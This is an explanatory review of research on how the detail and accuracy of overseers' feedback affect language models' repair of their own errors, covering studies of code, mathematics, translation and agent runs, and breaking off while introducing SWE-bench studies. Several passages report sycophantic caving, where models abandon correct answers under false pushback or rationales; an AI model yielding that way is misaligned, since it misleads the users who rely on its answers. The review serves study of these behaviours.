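# How the detail and accuracy of human feedback affect whether AI models repair their errors

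## Kinds of feedback and how repair is measured

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give wrong answers. Feedback is a person's reply to an answer. It is added to the conversation as text, and the model uses both its old answer and the feedback to write a new one. The model's parameters don't change. Programmers give feedback when they tell a coding assistant that a function crashes, and lawyers do when they correct a contract the model drafted. The overseer is whoever judges the answer and replies to it, either a person or a model standing in for one.

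Overseers differ in how much detail their feedback contains. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) applies an old distinction from research on human learning to language models. It separates verification, which is only a verdict of right or wrong, from elaboration, which is everything else a teacher adds. Elaboration covers very different kinds of feedback, so a comparison of feedback on AI answers needs finer levels.

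### How much the overseer says

In one school problem, a car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and then another 60 km at 60 km/h, and the task is to find its average speed. The first stretch takes two hours and the second takes one, so the average is 120 km / 3 hours = 40 km/h. A model might instead answer in three lines that list the two speeds, take their midpoint, (30 + 60) / 2 = 45, and conclude that the average speed is 45 km/h. An overseer could send any of these replies.

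| Kind of feedback | What the overseer tells the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare complaint | Only that the answer is wrong | "That's wrong." |
| Located error report | Where the error lies | "The mistake is in your second line." |
| Diagnosis | Why the answer is wrong | "You treated the two speeds as if the car spent equal time at each. It spent twice as long at 30." |
| Hint | Something that points towards the repair, without the answer | "Work out the total time first." |
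| Full correction | The right answer, text or code | "120 km in 3 hours is 40 km/h." |

An overseer may be able to give one kind of feedback in the table without being able to give the kinds listed before it. For example, someone who has the answer key but doesn't understand the mathematics can tell the model "it's 40" but can't say which line went wrong.

Few experiments separate all five kinds. *RECODE-H* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research programming tasks, comes closest. It has five cumulative levels of feedback: the log of the failed run, a short description of the error, its cause, guidance in words on how to fix it, and the exact code. Even the lowest level gives more information than a bare complaint, since a log often shows where a program crashed. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used three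 levels: saying only that the output is wrong, naming the problem, and giving the fix. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a bare complaint with messages in which a model explained which step was wrong and how to reach the right answer. Those messages combine a located error report, a diagnosis and a hint, so when they beat the bare complaint, it is unclear which part caused the improvement.

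### How far the feedback is true

Feedback of any kind can be wholly or partly false. Suppose the overseer replies to the answer of 45, "You can't just average the speeds. Weight them by distance." The first sentence is true, but the second names the wrong weights. The speeds should be weighted by time, two hours and one hour, which gives 40. Both stretches are 60 km long, so weighting by distance gives (60 × 30 + 60 × 60) / 120, which is 45 again. A model that follows this advice repeats its original answer, so someone who looks only at the two answers cannot tell whether it followed the advice or ignored it.

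Suppose instead that the model answers 40 and the overseer, thinking of the midpoint, replies "That's wrong." This is a false complaint about a correct answer, so the model should keep its answer and explain it.

Adding detail to feedback appears to make a model more likely to follow it, whether the feedback is true or false, so an overseer's detailed explanation can help more when it is right and do more damage when it is wrong. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) varied both accuracy and detail in notes that the experimenters inserted into the conversation, using questions where advice could change the outcome. When the model could see its own earlier reasoning, a note naming the right answer led it to repair 23.3% of its wrong answers, and adding a true rationale raised this to 71.4%. A note naming a wrong answer led it to abandon 1.9% of its right answers, and adding a false rationale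 raised this to 20.5%.

### Repair rate and breakage rate

The effect of feedback on a set of answers can be measured by the repair rate, which is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the breakage rate, which is the share of right answers that become wrong. Final accuracy, the share of all answers that are right after feedback, combines the effects of both, so it can obscure each rate.

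A small net change in accuracy can hide many changed answers, as an experiment by Lee (2026) in *Room to Reconsider* shows. Lee put 500 multiple-choice questions to OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, and answered every reply, right or wrong, with the same scripted message: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With replies limited to 256 tokens (word fragments), accuracy rose from 59.0% to 60.2%, a net gain of six correct answers, although more than a hundred answers had changed between right and wrong. About 56 of the 205 wrong answers became right, a repair rate of 27.3%, and about 50 of the 295 right answers became wrong, a breakage rate of 16.9%. At these rates, whether the message raises or lowers accuracy depends on how often the model was right to begin with.

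Research on human learners also gives a reason to count breakage. Borges and colleagues cite a 1996 review in which Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback harmed learners' performance in 38% of the cases they analysed.

The original papers use different names for these rates. Lee calls them the correction rate and the cave rate, while *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses "rational updating" and "unsupported yielding". In that paper, the experimenters supplied evidence when the model's answer was wrong but only pushback when it was right. Doing well on both measures would therefore show that a model can tell evidence from pressure. Lee's study cannot test this because it uses a single scripted expression of doubt. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also uses a different denominator, counting "progressive" and "regressive" flips as shares of all challenges. Counted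 this way, Lee's 27.3% and 16.9% would fall to about 11% and 10% for the same answers.

Repair is also harder to measure in long answers, because a model can fix the passage the overseer complained about and make another worse. To account for this, *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used logic puzzles that the model solves by filling in a grid. It measured separately the share of flagged cells that the model corrected and the share of correct cells that it left correct.

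### What can inflate a repair rate

A repair rate is supposed to measure whether the model used the feedback to fix its error. If the feedback reveals the final answer, the model can copy it instead, a problem called answer leakage. In *AdaTutor* (2026), a model played a student with a specified gap in knowledge. The simulated student answered correctly 82.5% of the time when the tutor's message revealed the answer, but only 7.5% of the time when the experimenters withheld the answer and asked again.

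Experimenters mask feedback to keep it from giving away the answer. Jiang and colleagues used a filter that replaced the final answer with a placeholder wherever it appeared in full, but they left the intermediate steps in place. In the car problem, such a filter would mask "40" but leave "120 km in 3 hours", so the model would only have to do one division. Masked feedback can therefore still come very close to a full correction. Even the word "wrong" narrows down the answer when there are few options, and on a yes-or-no question it gives the answer away. Miao and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately supply the exact code at their top feedback level to test whether a model can fit a correct piece into an existing project.

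A model may also correct an error by chance, because its answers vary from one run to the next. A model that solves the car problem in six runs out of ten may well turn 45 into 40 on a second try whatever the overseer wrote. Researchers can account for this by comparing repair after feedback with a fresh attempt, a new answer generated from the original task alone. Many experiments lack this comparison, but *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) included it in a study of faulty programs. For each program, a model either rewrote the lines that failing tests pointed to, rewrote the same number of unrelated lines, or solved the whole task afresh. The gain from targeted repair is how much more often it succeeds than the fresh attempt.

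*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) shows why tests of feedback need comparison messages. Do, Sonkar and Sachan gave models a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem and told them to play the student who had produced it. Another model wrote the teacher's messages. One message addressed the misconception behind the error, one addressed an unrelated misconception, and one only said the answer was wrong. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reached the right answer 94%, 93% and 92% of the time respectively. If they had tested only the first message, the 94% would have seemed to result from the accurate diagnosis. However, the model had not made the errors itself and could probably have solved most of these problems unaided, so the similar results may not carry over to errors that a model makes at the edge of its ability.

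The last hazard lies in the choice of which answers receive feedback at all. In the protocol of Jiang and colleagues, an answer key decides. Right answers stand, wrong ones go back to the model with feedback, and the cycle repeats for up to ten rounds or until the right answer appears. Accuracy in such a design cannot fall, and there is no breakage rate to report. It also rises rather easily. A program that guessed at random among four options would hit the right one within ten tries 94% of the time, so a high final score on a multiple-choice test shows little by itself. (The models in this study did worse at elimination than one would expect: they often clung to one or two options after the overseer had rejected them.)

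*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures both how often feedback leads a model to repair wrong answers and how often it leads the model to break right ones. A panel of models searched written solutions to competition mathematics problems for faulty steps. The model that had written the solutions then retried every one in which the panel reported a fault, including some whose final answers were right. When told only where the reported faults were, the model repaired 39.2% of the wrong answers and broke 5.3% of the right ones. When also given an explanation of each fault, it repaired 48.7% and broke 3.6%. A test that retried only wrong answers would have missed this reduction in broken right answers.

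### Who gives the feedback in experiments

In most of these studies, the feedback comes from a simulated overseer rather than a person. The overseer is a model that is usually given the correct solution. Miao and colleagues cite reproducibility and scale as reasons for this, and Choi and colleagues wanted to run up to ten rounds of correction on five benchmarks without an expert at hand for each. A simulated overseer also gives experimenters control they could hardly get from people, because it can write both a hint and a diagnosis for the same error, in the same style, thousands of times. But Jiang and colleagues found that some errors survived because the feedback was wrong or ambiguous, or missed the faulty step, even though the model that wrote it had the answer.

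Real users rarely give feedback. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which only 3.89% contained any, much of it no more detailed than "wrong". They interviewed 16 users to find out why. Several said that explaining why an answer is wrong is hard. One described checking answers as "more of a gut check", and another said they give up within 15 to 20 minutes if a task is not working. Most of this feedback is at the bottom of the scale of detail, and the people who give it have often not established whether the answer was wrong. Some of it is not about errors at all. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected feedback from real conversations, a model classed only 47.9% of it as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest reflected personal wishes, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe.

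Repeated correction is also tiring. In a user study by Choi and colleagues, experts who corrected summaries reported much less fatigue when they could edit the text directly than when they had to send the model one message after another.

Direct comparisons of people with simulated users give similar results. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play customers in a test of customer-service agents and compared them with 31 models in the same role. The models were too cooperative. They gave complete information at the outset, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting as people would. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks.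 A single message can read like a person's even if the simulator complains at the wrong moments and volunteers too much information, which may explain why annotators for *MemoryBench* (2025) had difficulty telling simulated feedback from human feedback.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined conversations in which an assistant had challenged something the user believed. A simulated user built on a GPT model disputed 21% of the challenges that a judging model rated correct and 49% of those it rated incorrect, while real users disputed 19% and 24%. The analysis was exploratory and relies on a model's judgment of who was right. If it holds, a complaint from a real person is only weak evidence of an error, whereas a complaint from a simulated overseer with the answer key is nearly proof of one. Most published repair rates therefore describe how models respond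 to feedback that is better informed, more patient and more often true than the feedback they get from the public.

### Four views of what limits repair

Researchers disagree about what limits repair. One view is that models lack information, so each added level of detail, from a bare complaint to a full correction, should repair more errors. A second view is that models can fix most errors once they know where they are, so pointing to the error gives a model nearly all the help it needs. Sceptics of both views reply that much apparent repair comes from simply trying again and would have happened without feedback. A fourth view is that the limit lies in the models themselves, which often fail to act on clear and correct feedback, a failure known as feedback resistance. These views differ on whether stronger models still need detailed feedback, how much harm it does when an overseer rejects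 a correct answer or misdescribes a real error, and how much an overseer must know before the feedback is worth giving.

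## The case that more detailed feedback repairs more errors

A model may fail to repair an error because it lacks a fact. Suppose it is writing code to reproduce an experiment from a research paper, and the original program used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.001, which the paper never mentions. If the overseer only says "that's wrong", the model must guess which of its choices is at fault. The overseer could also point to the line with the error, diagnose the learning rate as too high, or give the full correction, 0.001. Each added detail rules out more possible answers.

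The general argument for this view is that someone who uses true information well should, on average, do at least as well with it as without it. If models come close to using information this well, the repair rate should never fall as the overseer adds detail, and it should rise most when the overseer adds something the model could not work out alone. The argument fails for models that use information badly, and its critics object to it on this point.

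### Five levels of feedback on research code

The fullest test of this view is RECODE-H, a benchmark of 102 research programming tasks by Miao and colleagues. For each task, the model receives the text of a published paper, a description of the function or class to write, and the surrounding code. Tests run the model's program and the original under identical conditions and compare the results. Twenty-six annotators, all PhD-level researchers, checked these tests. The model has up to ten rounds to pass them all.

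Between rounds, OpenAI's o4-mini acts as the overseer. It sees the original code, the paper, the model's attempt and the error log. It is told to list every difference between the original code and the attempt, and to describe each at the benchmark's four upper levels, from a short description to the exact code. At the lowest level, the model gets only the log.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved within ten rounds. Each column adds to the one before it.

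| Model | Log only | + short description | + cause | + advice in words | + exact code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.4 | 45.1 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.6 | 38.2 | 47.1 | 52.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 5.9 | 10.8 | 16.7 | 19.6 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.8 | 26.5 | 43.1 | 49.0 | 70.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.7 | 24.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 37.3 | 58.8 |
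| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.8 | 27.5 | 34.3 | 47.1 | 58.8 |

No model solved fewer tasks when it got more detail, as the view predicts, but the gains were uneven. Averaged over the seven models, the short description added 12.5 percentage points, the cause 11.2, the advice in words only 5.0, and the code 15.3. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the advice added no solved tasks. Each task is worth about one point, so a small gain for one model could be chance, but advice added the least for six of the seven.

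Miao and colleagues write that the gains from advice and from code are both "more moderate" and suggest diminishing returns, but their results support this only for the advice. For GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, code brought a larger gain than any other feedback. The claim fits GPT-5 better, since it gained 7.9 points from the code and 15.7 from the short description. Later in the paper they write, more accurately, that richer advice in words brings diminishing returns until the overseer supplies code.

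Advice may add so little partly because the model already has the information. In Miao and colleagues' worked example, a function has to keep a minimum number of candidate words when a language model picks its next word. The short description already names the three operations that the original code uses for this (sort, gather and scatter). The cause of the error is that the model's own method may keep different words when two are equally probable. The advice is then to use sort, gather and scatter, which adds little to the description.

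More rounds can also make up for less detail. When GPT-5 had fifteen rounds instead of ten, it solved 54.9% of tasks with the log alone, about as many as it had solved in ten rounds with the cause. With advice in words it solved 96.3%, and with code 97.2%, so the advantage of having the code nearly vanished. (Most of these shares do not correspond to a whole number out of 102 tasks, so the longer run may have covered a different set.)

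### How often the models used the feedback

Miao and colleagues had GPT-5 compare each program before and after a revision to judge whether the model had adopted each comment and whether the error was gone. For six of the seven models, adoption rose most when the overseer added the cause of the error. GPT-5 adopted 80.2% of short descriptions and 93.0% of comments that also gave the cause, and its rate stayed about level with advice (91.0%) and code (91.8%). DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a similar pattern, adopting 75.3% of short descriptions, 87.9% of comments with the cause, 88.1% with advice and 86.8% with code.

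Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, adopted comments less often as they became more detailed, until they included code. It adopted 82.0% of short descriptions, 71.4% of comments with the cause, 67.8% of those with advice and 77.6% of those with code. The drop may be why advice did not help it repair more errors.

Adopting a comment didn't guarantee a repair. Even when it had the code, GPT-5 adopted a comment but failed to fix the error in 21.4% of cases. Fixes without adoption almost never happened, so Miao and colleagues conclude that feedback is the main driver of repair. That conclusion is too strong, because the judge compared the new code with the comment and would probably have counted a correct fix as adoption even if the model had found it on its own.

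Repair rates also depended on the type of error. About half of GPT-5's errors came from missing knowledge, such as an unwritten convention or a preference of the original programmers. Another third came from misreading the paper or the instructions, and most of the rest were ordinary programming mistakes. After feedback, GPT-5 adopted the comment and fixed the error for 72.5% of programming mistakes, 66.3% of knowledge gaps and 52.4% of misreadings. Weaker models did worse on misreadings. GPT-5-nano fixed 30.3% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro adopted fewer than half of the comments about them.

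In six of the seven models, feedback repaired knowledge gaps more often than misreadings. This fits the view that more detailed feedback repairs more errors. An overseer can easily supply a missing fact, whereas a model that misread the paper already had the information and may misread the comment too. The benchmark therefore also favours this view, because many of its errors are ones a model could hardly fix without being told. The problem about the car's average speed, by contrast, contains everything a model needs to solve it.

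### Limits of the benchmark

Each level of feedback includes everything in the levels below it, so messages get longer as they get more detailed. Nobody can tell from these results how well the cause or the advice would work alone, or whether sending only the code would work as well as sending everything. *Feedback Friction* has the same problem because it uses messages that mix types of feedback.

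The overseer is also far better informed than most people would be. Miao and colleagues tested human feedback on 50 failed programs. At every level, it raised GPT-5's average test pass rate less than feedback from o4-mini did, and neither raised it by more than about ten points. The annotators' comments tended to be incomplete and noisy, and often pointed out surface problems without explaining them. People who have not seen the solution may be unable to write feedback at the upper levels of this scale.

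The benefit of more detailed feedback varied even among simulated overseers. In a separate trial, Miao and colleagues varied which model wrote the feedback for GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5 wrote it, the average test pass rate rose from 28% with a short description to 39% with code. When o4-mini wrote it, the rate stayed between 29% and 31% at all four levels of detail. Pass rates were much lower in this trial than in the main experiment, so the two are hard to compare directly. But o4-mini wrote the feedback for every result in the table above, and in this trial its extra detail barely helped.

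The top level of feedback, where the overseer supplies code, needs separate treatment because fitting given code into an existing project is a useful skill but a different one from repair. An overseer who already has the exact code could often paste it in without the model's help. It is also unclear how exact the supplied code was. Miao and colleagues searched a sample of messages for passages of the original program and found them in only 19.5% of o4-mini's top-level messages, so many of its corrections may have been reworded or partial. They found such passages in just 2% of GPT-5's top-level messages, yet GPT-5 was the more helpful overseer, which suggests that the models receiving feedback were doing more than copying.

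Leaving out the top level weakens the case, but the share of tasks solved, averaged over the seven models, still nearly triples, from 14.6% with the log alone to 43.3% with advice in words.

Full information does not guarantee success, either. GPT-5 left 28.4% of tasks unsolved after ten rounds with code. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models a complete and exact list of the rules their texts still broke, and average success ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of how models use software tools under strict rules, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its errors after detailed error messages, and no other model reached 60%.

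### Guided revision outside code

In *Self-Refine* (2023), an early study of revision, Madaan and colleagues had one model write an answer, criticise it and revise it. They found that specific criticism helped more than generic comments. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reports that this method raised GPT-4's score on a code-optimisation task from 27.3 to 36.0. The same model wrote and criticised each answer, so the critic had no information that the writer lacked, and the study didn't test what an overseer adds.

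Later experiments used feedback from a better-informed overseer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers the broadest comparison, with 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, the humanities and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them. In the unguided condition, a model can keep revising its answer or stop if it sees nothing left to improve. In the guided condition, it receives each criterion its answer failed, reworded as an instruction ("The response should...").

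Models repaired far more errors with guidance than without it. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 18.7% of problems at first, and four rounds of revision raised that to 20.8% without guidance and 98.4% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3% without guidance and to 94.7% with it. Small models gained less. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.4% to 30.1% with guidance and fell to 1.0% without it.

This comparison overstates the benefit of detailed feedback for two reasons. First, the unguided models were never told that their answers had failed, and that information alone would have accounted for part of the difference. Second, the checklists came largely from reference answers, and Lee and colleagues asked the models that drafted them for very specific items, such as whether the response reaches a certain intermediate conclusion. A failed item can therefore reveal part of the solution, which makes the feedback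 closer to a hint or even a full correction than to a complaint.

Lee and colleagues also gave two of the models the whole checklist without saying which items they had failed. After one revision, Llama 3.1 70B passed 45.0% of problems with the checklist alone and 43.2% when told which items it had failed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 70.7% and 76.4%. Knowing which items had failed mattered much more over further rounds. By the last revision, Llama passed 48.2% with the checklist alone and 69.7% when told which items it had failed, and Gemini passed 75.8% and 94.7%.

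Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that models can revise but can't identify what needs fixing. A simpler explanation for the first revision is that the models didn't know what the graders wanted. Many of these tasks are open-ended, and someone writing an essay on inequality can't be expected to guess ten hidden criteria. Under both explanations, the models lacked information about what to fix.

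The clearest evidence comes from a version of the experiment in which the overseer disclosed only half of the checklist. The models fixed most of the problems in the disclosed half and made little progress on the rest. Both halves applied to the same answers and the same revisions, so a general benefit from trying again can't easily explain the difference.

Long research reports show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, tested three models as agents that search the web and write reports with citations. A simulated overseer saw how each report had scored on an expert's criteria. It named two or three themes that needed more research and the kind of evidence to look for, but had instructions not to restate the criteria. The agents had to find the facts themselves, so this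 feedback revealed much less than a failed checklist item.

GPT-4.1's score rose by 11.4 points after feedback, compared with 0.1 when it reviewed its own report. GPT-4.1-mini gained 15.4 points against 2.4, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 8.2 against a loss of 0.5. With feedback, the agents met 35% to 40% of the criteria they had missed before and lost 13% to 17% of those they had met. They lost almost as many when they reviewed their own work, so the feedback helped them fix more without breaking much more. The gains were largest in breadth and depth of analysis, at 16 to 30 points. Presentation, which the feedback didn't cover, improved slightly for one model and got worse for two.

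A second round of feedback helped much less. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained another 4.0 points, but GPT-4.1-mini gained only 1.3, and GPT-4.1 lost 5.0 because it dropped nearly a quarter of the criteria it had already met. These agents rewrite the whole report each time, so they can lose anything that was already right. Sabharwal and colleagues report that in an earlier study, *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), agents given narrower requests usually added what the overseer asked for but often lost material that had been fine.

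### Where more detail made revisions worse

The strongest evidence against this view comes from a translation study. *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) had seven models translate sentences from the British and German parliaments in six language directions. The same model or another one scored and commented on each translation. A rewriting model then produced a short and a long version of each comment. Both kept the score, the main problem and the recommendation, but the long version also kept the supporting detail and qualifications.

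In one example, a translation said "more than any other single factor" where the German meant "than all others combined". The short comment named the two inaccurate phrases and told the translator to revise them for accuracy. The long one also praised what the translation got right, explained how each phrase changed the meaning, and justified the score.

Short comments led to better revisions than long ones in all 42 combinations of model and language direction. On an automatic quality measure, revisions averaged 83.3 points after short comments and 80.7 after long ones. The original translations had averaged about 83.5, so the long comments made the text worse and the short ones barely changed its quality. On a smaller sample, translations improved by 0.4 points when the translators revised them without any comment.

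Some of the gap between short and long comments may be an artefact of rewriting them. Rewriting a comment almost word for word also lowered the quality of the revisions, by 1.9 points compared with the original comment. When Liu and colleagues asked the evaluators directly for short or long comments instead of rewriting them, the advantage of short ones shrank from 2.6 points to 1.2. No human judged the translations, but the direction of the result was the same in these checks and on a second automatic measure.

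This weakens the claim that every extra piece of feedback helps more than it weakens the claim that models fail because they lack information. Many of the translations were already good, so there were few errors to repair and many chances to introduce new ones. The overseer had no reference translation and knew nothing that the translator couldn't work out from the source sentence. The extra text in the long comments mostly elaborated on a problem that the short ones had already named, much like the advice in words that helped models so little in RECODE-H. Feedback seems to help when it gives the model a fact it lacks, which a longer message doesn't necessarily do.

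Liu and colleagues can't yet say why the long comments did harm. The detail may have led the translators to change too many things, or the short comments may have looked more like the direct instructions that models learn from in training. Length alone explained little, since longer comments did no worse than shorter ones within each group. Liu and colleagues did not compare the two groups using comments matched for information or length, which would help settle the question.

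## The case that showing where the error lies is enough

A model may need only the location of an error to repair it. Many errors are lapses in work that the model can mostly do, so the hard part of repair is finding the bad step in a long answer. Once an overseer points to that step, the model can keep everything before it, redo the step and continue from there. On this view, pointing to the error brings most of the benefit of a full correction, and the overseer can do it without knowing the right answer.

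A simple calculation shows how pointing to an error could help. Suppose a model gets each step of a 20-step solution right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95^20). If it makes its first error at step 10 and an overseer points to that step, it has eleven steps left to get right, and its chance of success rises to 57% (0.95^11). But this assumes that the model is as likely to get step 10 right on its second try as any other step. A model that misread the problem or lacks a fact will probably make the same mistake again.

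### The backtracking experiment

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models can find errors and whether they can fix them. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model, each with a label for the first wrong step. The five tasks are sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues, multi-step arithmetic and closing sequences of brackets. A solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. In one, the model drops a word from its list at the fourth step but gives the correct order at the end.

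At least three non-experts labelled each solution in four of the tasks, and a program labelled most of the bracket sequences. The non-experts' agreement scored between 0.979 and 0.998, where 1 is complete agreement. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the error or reported that there was none in only 52.9% of cases.

To test fixing, Tyen and colleagues used a procedure called backtracking:

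1. The model writes a solution one step at a time, with randomness turned off.
2. The experimenters look up the first wrong step in the labels. If there is none, they leave the solution alone.
3. Otherwise they cut the solution off just before that step and have the model write the step again, with randomness turned on.
4. The new step is often identical to the old one, so the model writes eight versions and the experimenters look for one that differs.
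5. The model finishes the solution from there, with randomness off again.

In backtracking, the model gets no feedback in words, never sees the failed step again, and has no sign that it made an error. A model that reads "the mistake is in your second line" has to interpret the message with the wrong line still in front of it, which may be harder. The direct editing that Choi and colleagues tested is closer to backtracking, because the overseer changes the answer itself. Backtracking also gives the model slightly more than the error's location, since the search for a different version steers it away from its original step.

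As a control, Tyen and colleagues ran the same procedure from randomly chosen locations. The table gives the results in percent.

| Task | Repair rate, true location | Repair rate, random location | Breakage rate, true location | Breakage rate, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Order from clues | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
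| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Closing brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Averaged over the five tasks, the model corrected 28.1% of its wrong answers when given the true error location and 13.9% when given a random one. About half of the repairs might have happened wherever the model restarted. This comparison probably understates the value of knowing the location, because a random guess often hits the true error in a five-step solution. On the bracket task, where solutions averaged more than 24 steps, the model corrected over three times as many answers with the true location as with a random one. The rates at which right answers became wrong are much less certain, since most tasks had only 45 right answers.

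The second half of the paper's title somewhat overstates the result. Even when given the true error location, the model failed to correct between 56% and 82% of wrong answers. Some of these failures may be new errors made after the restart, which a second round of backtracking might have caught. Tyen and colleagues still conclude that finding errors is the main bottleneck. Their evidence is that giving the location roughly doubled a low repair rate.

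They also mixed true and false locations to imitate an unreliable overseer. For most tasks, the repair rate exceeded the breakage rate once about 60% to 70% of the locations were true. Overall, GPT-4 located errors less accurately than that, as did a small classifier they trained to find errors.

Later work also restarts the model from before the error. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), the experimenters selected solutions they knew to be wrong, and the model itself identified the faulty thought and resumed from just before it. Models repaired more errors when they had written their reasoning as separate numbered thoughts than when they had written it as continuous text.

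The closest comparison for feedback that describes an error's location in words comes from Wang and colleagues' work on competition mathematics. When the feedback gave only the location, models repaired about four fifths as many wrong answers as when it also included an explanation, although they would have made some of those repairs just by trying again.

### Whether models can find errors now

Models still have trouble finding errors, even when they are given the correct solution. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models for the first wrong step in solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4o found it in 54.5% of solutions to grade-school problems and 39.3% of solutions to more advanced ones. With the correct solution, those figures rose only to 63.6% and 43.7%. A simulated overseer with the answer key can therefore know that an answer is wrong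 and still point to the wrong line.

Locating an error is hard partly because a correct solution may use a different method from the wrong one. When the models first rewrote the correct solution to follow the wrong one's method, most of them located errors better. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, went from 39.5% to 47.9% on the advanced problems. Whether a model could solve a problem had little to do with whether it could find the error in someone else's attempt.

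Newer models have not clearly closed the gap. *From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 found the first wrong step in 50.9% of mathematical solutions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 49.7% and Gemini 3 Pro in 36.4%. GPT-4o, an older model, supplied the labels, so some apparent misses may be labelling errors. The same three models scored between 28.6% and 34.7% when they had to propose a repair. This is only weak evidence against the claim that fixing is easy, because a judging model compared each proposal with one reference repair, and a sound alternative could have scored badly.

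Finding the error is harder when the answer is a long record of an AI agent's steps, such as opening files, running commands and reading the results. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the strongest model judged 81.6% of agents' steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases. *FALAT* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 identified the exact step that caused a failure in 38.8% of one set of agent records and 18.9% of another. A specialised search method raised these figures to 46.0% and 29.1%, and its wrong answers were usually close to the right step.

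In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, as judges of runs of up to 200 steps from software engineering, computer use and science. The best score was 26.8% on software runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. A 4-billion-parameter model that Rahman and colleagues trained on human labels beat all six. The weakness may therefore come more from how models are trained than from limits on what they can do.

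People also find mistakes in agents' runs harder to locate than those in the BIG-Bench Mistake puzzles. Rahman and colleagues' annotators agreed on the location of the first mistake at 0.73, on a scale where 1 is again complete agreement. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes locating the decisive error in an agent's run as requiring costly expert annotation. The task is hard partly because errors lead to more errors. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them followed from earlier errors of reasoning or planning, so an overseer who points to the command that failed may miss the error that caused it.

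### Fixing errors without finding them

Models are still weak at finding errors, but that may not be what limits their ability to repair them. *MDEVAL* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2024) tested 40 models on faulty programs in 20 programming languages. The models picked the faulty passage from four options less often than they repaired the whole program. They could rewrite a short program correctly without being able to say where the bug had been.

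Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found something similar in grade-school mathematics. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10.1% of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired 29.1% of them when Li asked it to check its work and correct any errors.

Li also had the models guess where their errors were and then gave them those guesses as hints. The repair rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8 out of 30, although Li writes in the abstract that the hints hurt all the models. Nobody checked the guesses against the true locations, so the rates may have fallen only because wrong guesses misled the models.

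An overseer can tell a model that its answer is wrong, so that it doesn't have to detect the error itself, without showing it where the error is. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested five models by telling them whether each of their answers was right. Accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than when the models reviewed their answers unaided, and much of the gain came from models leaving their right answers alone. The weaker models repaired few of the answers they were told were wrong. They may have also needed to know where the error was, or they may have been unable to fix it at all.

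### What true locations add in software repair

Knowing where the error lies should matter most when an answer is too long to redo, as with a large software project. Three studies used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The original developers' fixes show which files and lines needed changing, so experimenters can give a model the true locations. Human programmers made these bugs, so the studies measure how much knowing the location helps a model repair someone else's work.

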